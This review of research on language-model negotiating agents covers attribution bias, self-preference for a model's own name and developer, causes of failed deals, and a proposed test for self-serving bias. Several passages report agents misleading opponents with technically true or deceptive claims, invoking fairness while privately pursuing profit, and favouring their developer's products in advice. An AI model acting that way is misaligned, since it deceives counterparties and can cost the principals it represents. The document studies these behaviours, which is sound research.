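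As with the debaters' one-sided lists of arguments, this would not require a wish to win. Most of the differences Cho and colleagues found are much smaller than the one in this example, but their summaries came from a single step, and small omissions could accumulate over several steps. Cho and colleagues suggest checking a summary for omissions before passing it on, and saying so whenever a role carries over between tasks.

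Their data can't show whether a partisan summary changes a model's estimate of the outcome, because the text included the court's ruling and left nothing to predict. Babcock and colleagues withheld the judge's award from their students for this reason. The Swiss decisions could be used to test predictions if the rulings and the court's reasoning were removed and the models had not learned the outcomes in training. A model could take each side of a case in separate conversations and privately estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning. None of the three studies collected such an estimate, so they don't show whether a model that argues for one side also expects that side to win.

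## How language models share out credit and blame, and whether they favour themselves

Two companies dividing the profit from a joint project might agree that each one's share should match its contribution and still argue about who contributed more. If their agents both claim too much credit, as couples in Ross and Sicoly's study did for housework, the two claims will add up to more than the profit.

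### Explaining an invented success or failure

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases using business situations, such as a marketing manager launching a new service. In the test for self-serving bias, a model reads that it succeeded at a task and rates on a seven-point scale how far internal factors, such as its own ability, explain the result. In a separate conversation, it reads that it failed at the task.

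In its simplest form, the score is the rating after success minus the rating after failure, divided by the larger of the two. A model that answers 6 and 3 scores 0.5, but so does a model that answers 2 and 1, even though its ratings differ by only one point.

Eighteen of the 20 models scored above zero, and the average was about 0.2. But eight were within 0.1 of zero, and even models from the same company could differ greatly: GPT-4o scored 0.59 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.08. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so their individual scores are now mostly of historical interest.

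The test would be weak evidence even with current models, because the result is invented. The model has done no work that it could misjudge, so it can only guess at a plausible explanation. If capable managers usually succeed, skill is a sensible explanation for a success and bad luck for a failure, whoever the manager is. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) found that models, including Llama 3.3 70B, also tend to credit other people's successes to effort or ability and blame their failures on circumstances. A model that is this generous to everybody isn't favouring itself.

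A better test keeps the event fixed and changes who was responsible. Malberg and colleagues did this to test for a different bias, the fundamental attribution error, which is the tendency to blame people's character for what their situation made them do. The model explains a controversial action, once as the person who did it and once as an observer. It scores highest for the bias if it blames the situation in the first role and the person's character in the second.

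| | Success against failure | Own action against another's |
|---|---|---|
| **Phi-3.5** | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| **Mistral Small** | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The average on the second test was only 0.10, and Phi-3.5, which had the highest score on the first, came close to zero. The two tests measure different things, so the low second scores don't prove that the first scores were spurious, but they make them weaker evidence of favouritism. The models were also only slightly more optimistic about their own future than about somebody else's (0.06 on average).

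Favouritism was much stronger when models chose which of two people should receive a reward. They tended to favour the person from their own group, with an average score of 0.41, although GPT-4o scored zero. This bias could matter to a principal, but the choice involved no judgment about who had earned the reward.

### Credit and blame for shared risks

The agents in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* judged events they had taken part in. Noah Okada and colleagues had 800 Llama 3.3 70B agents play a foraging game in pairs and compared them with 764 people who had played the same game.

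Each player chooses one of nine locations. Location 1 is worth 1 point, location 5 is worth 25 and location 9 is worth 81, but a predator is more likely to attack at the higher numbers, and an attack costs 10 points. The players learn the risks over 120 rounds alone and then play 60 rounds with a partner, in which both choose privately and go to the midpoint of their choices, rounded up. If one chooses 3 and the other 6, both go to location 5, where each gains 25 points, or loses 10 if the predator attacks.

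After every round, each player sees both choices and states how much of the credit or blame is their own. The options are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where 0.5 means equal responsibility. The answer doesn't affect the points and the partner never sees it, so players gain nothing by exaggerating.

On average, people claimed 0.081 more of the credit for gains than of the blame for losses. The agents' bias was less than half as large, at 0.031. Both differences are statistically significant.

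The averages hide a difference in who was biased. The next table separates the player who chose the safer location from the one who chose the riskier location, and adds their shares together:

| | People: credit | People: blame | Agents: credit | Agents: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safer player** | 47% | 30% | 43% | 43% |
| **Riskier player** | 66% | 62% | 66% | 57% |
| **Sum** | 113% | 92% | 109% | 100% |

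The sums only approximate a role gap, because each figure is an average over players. After a loss, the two agents agreed that the riskier one deserved about 57% of the blame. After a gain, the riskier agent claimed 66% of the credit, while the safer one would have given it 57%. The agents therefore disagreed only about credit, whereas people disagreed about both credit and blame. Much of people's bias came from safer players, who accepted little blame for losses but claimed almost half the credit for gains.

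Even the agents' gap over credit might not be self-serving. The researchers prompted each agent with one of three attitudes to risk, the boldest being that risk-taking is generally worthwhile. An agent with this attitude might give a bold choice more credit whoever made it, while a more cautious partner might give it less. They would then disagree because they held different principles, like the two systems in the coordination game by Stastny and colleagues.

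### A narrow range of answers

Agents chose the midpoint, 0.5, in 74% of rounds and never claimed full responsibility. Over 60 rounds, a typical agent used about two of the five options, while a typical person used four. The options are 0.25 apart, so an agent that moved up one step after about one gain in eight and otherwise chose the midpoint could produce the whole 0.031 difference.

This makes the comparison with people less clear. An agent that would put its share at 55% has to choose between 50% and 75%, so the scale could hide a small bias. The agents also varied less than people. Relative to the variation within each group, the biases are nearly the same size, 0.43 standard deviations for agents and 0.48 for people.

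The format may also have encouraged repetition. Every prompt included a table of the agent's earlier rounds and attributions, and the agent replied with a single number and no reasoning. An agent that had answered 0.5 ten times in a row could easily continue the pattern. Models that reason before answering might use more of the scale, in either direction.

All 800 agents were copies of Llama 3.3 70B, run with three different prompts. The large sample makes the averages precise for that model in this game, but Okada and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently.

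### Whether attribution affects compromise

A bias in attribution matters to a negotiation only if it changes what an agent does. The agents did compromise once they had a partner, with cautious ones choosing riskier locations and bold ones choosing safer ones. The researchers estimated how much weight each player gave to the choice they expected from their partner, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means matching it. The average was 0.21 for agents and 0.34 for people.

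People who gave their partner more weight were less biased about credit and blame. The correlation was −0.25, so each measure explains about 6% of the variation in the other. Among agents the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04, which could be due to chance, after the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues conclude that the agents' attributions were largely unrelated to their willingness to compromise.

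That conclusion is reasonable for the agents, but the contrast with people is weaker than it sounds. The same adjustment reduced the human correlation to −0.13, and the difference between −0.13 and −0.04 could also be due to chance. A different analysis, however, found a significantly stronger link in people. Attribution doesn't explain much about who compromises in either group.

The game also couldn't end in impasse, because the rules sent both players to the midpoint regardless of their wishes. Their payoffs were equal however they divided the credit, so an agent that thought it deserved two-thirds of the credit had no chance to demand two-thirds of the points.

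### Preferring one's own name and company

A model can also favour itself as a product. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models eight positive words, such as "love", and eight negative ones, such as "failure", and asked them to put one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. In the ordinary web versions of the products, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all favoured their own names, in between 87% and 98% of the pairings.

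When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o through the API, the programmers' interface, the figure fell to 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini, which is about chance. They suspected that the model had no information about which model it was. The web version apparently begins with a hidden instruction telling the model that it is ChatGPT, which the API version lacks. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered Claude 2.0 when asked through the API which version of Claude they were.

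This confusion allowed Lehr and colleagues to change a model's identity with one sentence in the prompt. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of its pairings when told it was ChatGPT, but in only 0.2% when told it was Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to favour whichever identity it was given, although it was close to neutral between Gemini and GPT when told it was ChatGPT.

The preference extended to developers. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of pairings as ChatGPT and in 10% as Gemini. Identity had less effect on how the models rated chief executives. GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman under either identity, though less strongly as ChatGPT.

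This is a strong design for showing cause, because the model and the words stay the same while the identity changes. But the task forces a choice for every word, so a slight preference could produce a nearly unanimous result. The sentence that assigns an identity also mentions the name and the company, and that mention alone might make the model favour them. A prompt that described ChatGPT without telling the model that it *was* ChatGPT would help to separate the effect of the mention from the effect of the identity.

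The researchers also asked for advice on practical decisions. In one, GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot that a hospital was considering, using a seven-point scale. When assigned the identity of ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When assigned the identity of Gemini, it rated them 4.57 and 5.12. Across 12 such comparisons, which also covered security software and a job candidate who praised one of the models, the ratings favoured the assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests.

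These effects are much smaller than the word associations suggest. On average across the published ratings, a change of identity moved the difference between the two options by about a third of a point. That could change which of two similarly rated products comes out ahead, but it wouldn't earn a bad product a good rating.

### Bargaining with the developer or for it

Suppose a company uses an agent to buy a software subscription from the firm that developed the agent's model. The developer would accept as little as $80 and the subscription is worth $100 to the company, but the agent overrates it at $110. This bias widens the bargaining range and makes a deal more likely, but the agent might pay $105, which would leave the company $5 worse off than with no deal.

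If the agent instead sells for its developer, the same bias works as it does in people. The agent might think $95 is the least a fair buyer would pay, and lose a customer who offers $90 for something the developer would have sold for $80. A preference for the developer could therefore lose the developer a sale, as well as costing a user money in a different negotiation.

When agents on both sides run on the same model and have the same identity, they may both overrate their developer's products. This shared error would affect the price but wouldn't create a role gap.

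Lehr and colleagues did not test any of this directly. Their experiments involved no bargaining or judgments of a fair price, and no model had a duty to a principal that might have outweighed its preference. They also varied the model's identity rather than its principal, and telling an agent that it represents OpenAI may have a different effect from telling it that OpenAI trained it. The results give users a reason to get a second opinion from another company's model before buying from the developer of their own, but they are not good evidence that the agent will fail to reach a deal.

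### Whether inflated credit would prevent a deal

The averages from the foraging game give a rough idea of how much disagreement over credit could matter. Suppose two agents are dividing $100,000 from a joint project, and an arbitrator will divide it by contribution if they can't agree. If each agent expects the arbitrator to share its own view of the credit, and those views match the game's averages, the riskier agent expects $65,600 and the safer one expects $43,400, which together exceed the $100,000 by $9,000.

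Under the optimism condition, the two sides can still settle if arbitration would cost them at least $9,000 in total. They would have an $11,000 bargaining range if it cost each side $10,000, but none if it cost each side $4,000. If the project had lost money, the agents' estimates of blame would add up to about 100%, so there would be hardly any gap between them.

This calculation assumes that the agents act on their attributions, but the game gives little reason to believe they do. Inflated self-assessment can keep people from reaching deals, as in the quiz experiment in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* No comparable result links a model's attributions to its bargaining, so a measured attribution bias is only a weak reason to expect impasse, and mainly in disputes where a party loses little by holding out.

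## Negotiations between language-model agents and the causes of no deal

Agents that negotiate with each other nearly always reach a deal when a profitable one exists. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of itself over supply contracts, and 24 of 2,160 negotiations (1.1%) ended without agreement. By comparison, 28% to 35% of student pairs failed to settle the road-accident case when they knew from the start which side they were on.

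The students had a harder task, with 27 pages of testimony to disagree about, while the agents received the prices and costs as plain numbers. A low failure rate also doesn't show that agents are unbiased. The experiments below mostly measure things other than the role gap, but they give some evidence about the causes of failure.

### Supply contracts and a rational benchmark

In the supply-chain game, a seller makes goods for $30 a unit and a buyer resells them for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. For up to ten rounds, they take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they never agree. When demand is high, 80 units cost the seller $2,400 and bring the buyer about $4,560, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off than no deal.

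A buyer with high demand wants to appear to have low demand, because the seller would then accept less. Rational bargainers can still agree quickly. A small order is less attractive to a high-demand buyer, who could sell 80 units, so asking for a small order is credible evidence of low demand. In the theoretical benchmark, the two sides always agree and take 1.25 rounds on average, compared with 2.98 for the agents.

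By the published rates, about 19 of the 24 failures happened when demand was low. This fits the theory of private information, because a buyer with low demand has to convince a doubtful seller that demand is low. But low demand also leaves only about $960 to share instead of $2,160, which might make agreement harder for other reasons.

The model mattered more. All but one of the failures came from the weakest third of the models (GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the three strongest had none. Another 1,920 negotiations paired different models, such as GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro, and all ended in a deal. The sellers in all of these negotiations lacked the same information about demand, so private information alone doesn't seem to stop capable agents from agreeing in this game.

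Weak models were more likely to accept a bad deal than to miss a good one. In 138 of the agreements, one side accepted terms on which it should have expected to lose money, despite instructions to refuse them. Its principal would have preferred an impasse. There were nearly six times as many of these agreements as failed negotiations, and GPT-4o mini made them 36% of the time.

Overall, the agents captured 95.4% of the available profit. Failed negotiations account for 1.1 percentage points of the shortfall, and deals that lost money account for 0.6. Most of the rest came from contracts for the wrong quantity.

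Delay looks more costly, but only because the game's rules reduced profits with every round, as the agents knew. At a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a $1,000 profit agreed in the third round is worth $810. After discounting, the agents kept 66% of the available profit, compared with 96% for the benchmark. The researchers treat the figure as a stress test, because a round between agents takes only seconds in practice.

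Unlike the fixed legal fees in the accident case, this kind of delay can't close the bargaining range, because taking 10% off a profit never turns it into a loss.

Some of the delay came from hard bargaining that earned the seller more. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5 mini, it held out longer and earned more than GPT-5 mini did with the roles reversed, averaging $931 against $680. Other delays came from poorly chosen opening offers. Sellers who moved first proposed about 60 units on average, which is too many for a buyer with low demand and too few for one with high demand.

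The agents also divided the profit more equally than the benchmark. When the seller could wait much longer than the buyer, the buyer received 40% of the profit, compared with about 13% under the benchmark. When the advantage was reversed, the buyer received 71%, compared with 91% under the benchmark. If both agents considered a roughly equal split fair, they would have had little to disagree about, which might help explain why so few negotiations failed. They may also have failed to understand how much bargaining power patience gave them.

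The researchers had a language model compare the agents' messages with their private reasoning and flag cases in which an agent appealed to fairness while reasoning about its own profit. Among Google's models, sellers did this more often than buyers, by 9 percentage points, and among Alibaba's, buyers did it more often by about the same amount. This is evidence that agents used fairness to argue for their own side, but it doesn't establish what either side privately considered fair.

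### When one side knows both limits

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested the effect of private information by varying who knew what. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargained with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller named a price at the same time and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

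Each model played 80 negotiations under each of four conditions. The counts below follow from the published deal rates, and the shares are the range across the five models:

| Who knew both reservation values | Failed negotiations | Buyer's share of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Both sides** | 2 of 400 | 50% to 56% |
| **Only the seller** | 4 of 400 | 58% to 70% |
| **Only the buyer** | 3 of 400 | 32% to 37% |
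| **Neither side** | 2 of 400 | 40% to 53% |

Hiding the reservation values made almost no difference to the number of deals, but the game made agreement unusually easy. The seller's limit for a kilogram of rice was always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so both could always have accepted $2.10. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem therefore doesn't apply. A game in which the two ranges overlapped would be a better test of whether private information causes impasse.

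The informed side also did worse, contrary to what theory predicts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed agent tended to open with an extreme price and the informed agent conceded towards it. Knowing the other side's limit may have made the informed agents too accommodating.

The informed agents did try to mislead their opponents. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rated their honesty at between 1.0 and 1.3 on average, on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements and 2 means withholding information. In one negotiation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called $1.95 a "fair price" when its own limit was $1.29, which might have been a bluff or a sincere but partisan judgment. Misleading claims rarely prevented a deal.

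Training made agreement less likely. Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded agents for financial profit, which made them stronger but less honest negotiators. When they trained both sides together, the combined payoff fell below that of the untrained agents. The price in this game only divides the gains, so the combined payoff can fall only if fewer deals are made. The trained agents demanded more, which could easily cause impasses without any change in what they considered fair.

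### Slow concessions

When both negotiators are language models, it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one side with a program that follows fixed rules. The program has its own limit and gradually concedes towards it. It walks away only after several rounds, and only if the current offer is beyond its limit. Each of 13 models played 1,200 negotiations in which a deal was possible and 600 in which it wasn't.

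Twelve of the models closed between 95.1% and 99.9% of the possible deals. The exception was GPT-4o mini, a much older model, which closed 52.2%. Zhang and colleagues also gave the models the program's limit, urgency and bargaining style. This hardly improved GPT-4o mini's results, so its failures had little to do with private information.

The same experiment provides clean evidence that slow concessions cause impasse. Zhang and colleagues ran three simple negotiators that differed only in how much of the remaining distance to their own limit they gave up with each offer:

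| Concession per offer | Possible deals closed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 92.2% |

Even the most stubborn negotiator closed most deals because the program on the other side kept conceding. Two stubborn negotiators would reach far fewer deals with each other. Suppose the bicycle seller, whose limit is $80, opens at $150, and the buyer, whose limit is $100, opens at $30. If each gives up 30% of the remaining distance to their own limit each time, their offers cross after six concessions each. At 10%, they need 19 concessions each, and at 1% they need nearly 200. With a ten-round deadline, only the pair conceding 30% would reach a deal, although all three pairs have the same $20 bargaining range.

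A self-serving view of the fair price could slow an agent's concessions in this way, but so could an instruction to bargain hard. Some stubbornness also benefits the principal. GLM-5.1 missed about 5% of the possible deals but kept 72% of the gains in those it closed, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro missed almost none but kept only 52%. With missed deals counted as zero, GLM-5.1 still earned its principal about 31% more than Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro did.

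### Opening offers

An extreme opening offer leaves a wider gap to close before a deadline. Psychologists also find that people anchor, meaning the first number they hear pulls their later judgments towards it. If agents on opposite sides each anchored on their own opening offer, they might never agree.

Most of the evidence for anchoring in agents concerns the prices of deals they reached. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each negotiate 100 sales against itself, with the seller always opening. The researchers expressed each price as a position between the seller's limit and the buyer's. The rank correlation between opening and final positions was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, where 1 would mean that both positions ranked the sales in the same order.

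These correlations probably overstate the effect. The limits varied from sale to sale, but the openings clustered at round numbers, especially 50. Suppose a seller always opens at 50 and settles at 45. If the limits are 20 and 60, those prices are 75% and 63% of the way from the seller's limit to the buyer's. If the limits are 40 and 80, they are 25% and 13% of the way. Both percentages fall even though neither price has changed. Assigning the opening offer at random would show how much it affects the final price.

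The final positions were also close to the opening ones, which suggests that buyers gave in easily. A habit of opening at 50 made agreement simple in this game, because the seller's limit was never above 40 and the buyer's was never below 60. Ríos and colleagues don't report how often negotiations failed, so their results don't show that anchoring causes impasse.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared agents with people in the same negotiation over a house, using human data from an earlier experiment. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated against itself 100 times. People typically settled at $230,000. The models' median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500, and their buyers' offers centred on $225,000.

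Shah and colleagues see this as evidence that the models anchored at an extreme. But the buyer prompts they published, which come from a variation on the experiment, set the buyer's target at $225,000. If the main experiment used the same target, the agents were at least partly following their instructions.

The house sale resembles the human experiments on bias in one respect: both sides also received recent prices for three similar houses nearby. A partisan seller could point to the house that sold for $239,600 and a partisan buyer to the one that sold for $213,300, much as Pennsylvania's teachers and school boards chose different districts for comparison. But there was little to argue about, because each house sold for between $124 and $125 per square foot, which would put a house of 1,846 square feet at about $230,000. The human price was therefore the obvious answer as well as the midpoint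 of the range.

To compare how the two sides conceded, Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each negotiator's offers:

offer in turn x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

The curve is S-shaped. Its centre is d, half of its total movement is b, the pace of the concessions depends on a, and their timing depends on c. From the pace and the number of turns T, the researchers calculated a rigidity index:

rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

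The index is close to 1 when a negotiator makes all its concessions in one short burst, and close to 0 when it spreads them over the whole negotiation. Human buyers scored 0.64, while GPT-4.1 mini's buyers scored 0.008. Human sellers also scored higher than the sellers from three of the four models. But a seller who holds firm for four turns and then gives up everything in the fifth also counts as rigid, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a deal is less likely. The study reports no agreement rate that could show whether it is.

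Shah and colleagues found a more worrying rigidity when they changed the sellers' circumstances. GPT-4.1 mini sold the house for a median of $232,500 whether the seller had plenty of interested buyers or was desperate for cash. With o4-mini, the desperate seller got $235,000 and the confident one got $226,300. An agent that takes so little account of its principal's circumstances could hold out for a better price when the principal badly needs a sale.

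### Knowledge that agents don't use

If ignorance about the other side caused most impasses, telling agents what the other side wants should reduce them. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-235B play both sides of a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. They gave some agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities and ran 100 negotiations for each combination of informed and uninformed agents.

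In their private reasoning, the informed agents correctly identified from the lists what the other side wanted, usually early in the negotiation. But when only the seller had this information, the buyer's results improved and the seller's got worse. The sellers often gave buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return.

Cosentino and colleagues measured how far each offer moved toward what the agent thought the other side preferred, and whether it also improved the terms that mattered most to the agent. A good negotiator who knows that the buyer wants early delivery would offer it in exchange for a higher price. The agents often moved toward the other side's preferences without improving their own most important terms, and the final terms depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on either side's priorities.

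In that game, the missed trades mainly reduced the value agents got from their deals, because each side's reservation value was its worst permitted contract, and almost any deal was better than none. When fewer contracts are acceptable to both sides, missed trades could also prevent a deal. Suppose a car seller needs at least $30,000 with delivery in a month, or $30,500 with delivery in a week. A buyer would pay at most $29,500 for the slow delivery but $31,000 for the fast one. If the agents negotiate only over the price of slow delivery, they will never agree, although both would gain from fast delivery at $30,750.

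Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in bargaining over a single price. In every round, their agents privately estimated the program's limit, urgency and bargaining style, but these estimates generally didn't improve as the negotiation went on. Supplying the correct probabilities closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's results and the best possible ones.

These are records of what an agent believed, which few negotiation experiments provide. But they concern what the other side wants or would accept. An agent could correctly estimate a seller's limit at $80 and still believe that the fair price is $85 or $95, so better knowledge of the limit wouldn't remove a disagreement about the fair price.

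### Agreements recorded as failures

Some reported impasses are mistakes by the software that reads the conversation. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had two small Llama models divide 100 units of each of two goods. In one set of 30 free-form negotiations with Llama 3.1 8B, the software recorded three failures, and the researchers read all three transcripts.

Two of the three negotiations recorded as failures were clear agreements. In one, an agent confirmed a division of 60 units and 40 units but never wrote the word "ACCEPT", which the software required. In the other, the agent wrote the word on the same line as the terms instead of on its own line. The third was confused, because an agent made a new proposal and accepted it in the same message. The true success rate was therefore about 97%, not the recorded 90%. An earlier run with cruder software had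 recorded a rate of only 70%.

This kind of error could create a false link between bias and impasse. Agents that disagree strongly may argue longer and reach a messier compromise, which the software would be more likely to miss. An experimenter would then see more failures among pairs with large role gaps, even if every pair had reached a deal.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a second model from a different company reread a sample of the negotiations, including all 24 failures. It classified the outcomes as deal or no deal the same way as the first model, so those failures are probably genuine.

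Albayaydh and Zhao also tried a task in which three agents had to agree on an exact division of five jobs within six rounds. Only one of 24 attempts succeeded. The task may have been too hard for such a small model, or the strict message format may have caused the failures. They couldn't tell which, because they didn't keep the transcripts.

### People and agents in the same exercises

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business students negotiate with agents in exercises from a negotiation course. The students sold a property in one exercise and played either a recruiter or a job candidate in the other. About 8% of the 89 property negotiations and 7% of the 55 job negotiations ended without a deal.

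These rates are higher than those for most pairs of agents, but the exercises were different, and it is unclear whether the students or the agents caused the failures. Even a direct comparison with the agents in *PieArena* would favour the agents, because Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and dropped those that failed a trial negotiation, either by not producing a verified agreement or by not walking away when no good deal existed. However, they also counted any agreement between agents that they couldn't verify as no deal, which could inflate the agents' no-deal rate.

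People also reach agreement in most exercises of this kind. In another job negotiation, 23 pairs of students captured 87% of the available value on average. Their results varied so little that no pair can have ended with no value, unless the average excludes failed negotiations. GPT-5 captured 96% when it negotiated with itself, and Claude Opus 4.5 captured 80%. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also cites experiments by Davis and Hyndman (2021) in which people with private information usually agreed without much delay.

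The high failure rate in the accident case may therefore have more to do with the dispute than with the difference between people and agents. In the accident case, a self-serving prediction of the judge's award can make refusing an offer look profitable. In the supply-chain game, an agent that refuses its last offer gets nothing, so it might consider a $600 share unfair and still gain by accepting it. Two agents could have a large role gap in such a game and still almost always agree.

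None of the studies above compared each side's private view of a fair or likely outcome with whether the two sides reached a deal. The near absence of impasse is good news for principals making simple purchases, but we can infer much less from it about disputes where the evidence is ambiguous and a judge or arbitrator will decide if the parties don't settle.

### Deals for real principals

The agents in Anthropic's Project Deal had real principals, but their 186 completed deals don't give a failure rate without the number of attempts. It would also be hard to tell which failed attempts had a bargaining range. Experimenters know whether a range exists because they set both sides' limits, but a real seller might not know her own limit until somebody makes an offer.

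A principal might also give her agent the wrong limit. Suppose a bicycle seller would accept $80, but she overestimates the bicycle's value and tells her agent to accept nothing below $95. The buyer's agent has a limit of $90. Both agents follow their instructions, and a deal that would have left both principals better off fails. Replacing the seller's agent with an unbiased one wouldn't help unless the new agent questioned her limit before the bargaining began.

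## Designing a test for self-serving bias in a negotiating agent

Experiments on language models have mostly measured judgments and deals in separate studies, while the road-accident experiments measured both in the same people. In 1995 the researchers also varied when students learned their side, which let them connect the bias to failed negotiations. Most of that design would work for agents, and parts of it would be easier because an experimenter can run one model hundreds of times and copy a conversation at any point.

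A test could go like this:

1. Write a new dispute over money, with evidence that experts interpret differently, and have a judge decide it.
2. Start every run in a fresh conversation. Assign some agents at random to the plaintiff or the defendant, and give others no side, so that they serve as neutral readers.
3. Tell half of the agents with a side which one it is before they read the file, and tell the other half afterwards.
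4. Ask each agent in private what the judge will award and what settlement would be fair.
5. Pair the agents and let them negotiate, with fees for delay and the judge's award if they fail.
6. Compare the private answers between sides, and the number of failed negotiations between the early and late groups.

### A case that no model has read

The accident case would be a poor choice. The award of $30,560 has been in print since the 1990s, so a model might have memorised it, or might recognise the experiment and answer as the students did. Developers often keep their training data secret, so *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* recommends generating new tasks for each test. The experimenter could also ask a separate copy of the model whether the new file resembles any known study.

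The new dispute has to be hard, because an easy one would leave little room for bias. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) expect competent decision-makers to answer easy questions correctly whatever the parties argue. They wanted legal questions on which competent experts disagree, so they chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. Those appeals are public, so a new case file shouldn't copy them, but an experimenter could draft several disputes, show them to a few lawyers and keep the ones that divide the lawyers most.

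Suttle and Lillis point out that a hard question has no agreed answer to check a model against. A test can still score how well an agent predicts a judge's award, whether or not the award is right. The average award of several judges would be a better target, because one judge may be unusually generous.

### Sides, neutral readers and timing

Each model should represent the two sides equally often. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, every agent played both sides and went both first and second, because the description of a game might favour one party and the opening offer might act as an anchor.

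The neutral readers should be the same model as the negotiators, with the same file and questions, because a different model might give a different estimate for reasons unrelated to the role. Cho and colleagues used a similar no-role baseline, but its summaries favored defendants in criminal cases, so leaving out the role doesn't guarantee neutrality. A second group, told to be impartial, would provide a check.

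Negotiators who learn their side only after reading the background may still be biased. Paese and Yonker (2001), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Egocentric Fairness Judgments in Negotiation*, varied when participants learned their role in a simulated wage dispute. Participants' judgments of a fair settlement were most biased when they could read the background knowing their role, but those who learned it afterwards were still significantly biased. Comparing early and late groups therefore measures only the part of the bias that comes from knowing one's side while reading.

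In a model that part could be small, because the model can still read the whole file when it answers. If the early and late groups fail equally often, the agents might be unbiased or equally biased in both groups. The role gap would help distinguish these two cases.

Changing when the agent learns its role also changes where the role appears in the prompt, and an instruction at the end of a long document may have more influence than one at the start. To control for this, the experimenter can give both groups the same role sentence right after the file. The early group would also see that sentence before the file. In its place, the late group would see a sentence of similar length saying that it will learn its side later.

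### Asking in private

Both private questions from the accident case would work for agents, as long as the fairness question is about what a neutral third party would consider fair. A cash bonus for accuracy has no obvious equivalent for agents, but the experimenter can tell the agent that its prediction will be judged only on accuracy and that the other side will never see it.

Asking people for an estimate can change what they do next, as it may have done for the students in the 1995 experiment who learned their sides late. With a model, an experimenter can avoid this by copying the conversation just before the bargaining, asking the questions only in the copy, and letting the original negotiate. Another group of models could write down an estimate before learning their sides and keep it in view while bargaining, to test whether the commitment itself helps.

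The copy can also rate the importance of each argument in the file from 0 to 10, before bargaining can influence the ratings. Hippel and Hoeppner's replication suggests that one-sided weighing of the arguments is worth measuring.

The experimenter can keep the sealed offers from the original experiment for the negotiation. Agents would enter each offer as a number in a fixed field, so the software couldn't miss an agreement hidden in a message.

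### Measures and an invented example

Suppose the experimenter runs the early group 100 times on each side. On average, the plaintiff's agents predict an award of $42,000, the defendant's agents predict $34,000, and a hundred neutral readers predict $37,000. The standard deviation within each group is $10,000. The judge awarded $35,000. These figures are invented.

Writing P, D and N for the three average predictions and J for the judge's award, the measures of judgment are:

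| Measure | Formula | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| **Role gap** | P − D | $8,000 |
| **Plaintiff's agents, distance from neutral** | P − N | $5,000 |
| **Defendant's agents, distance from neutral** | N − D | $3,000 |
| **Plaintiff's agents, error** | P − J | $7,000 |
| **Defendant's agents, error** | D − J | −$1,000 |
| **Neutral readers, error** | N − J | $2,000 |

The two distances add up to the role gap. The experimenter can also calculate the gap and the distances for fair settlements, but not the errors, because no ruling establishes what is fair. The remaining measure is the early group's impasse rate minus the late group's.

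The model overestimated the award by $2,000 when it had no side. Representing the defendant lowered its estimate by $3,000, which happened to bring it closer to the ruling. The defendant's agents were therefore the most accurate, and they would have looked unbiased if the test had measured only accuracy.

The standard error of the role gap, which shows how far it might move by chance if the experimenter repeated the runs, is:

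√(10,000²/100 + 10,000²/100) ≈ $1,414

The gap is more than five times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about $5,200 to $10,800. The $2,000 difference between the two distances is smaller than its standard error of about $2,450, so the example gives no good reason to think that the plaintiff's agents are more biased than the defendant's.

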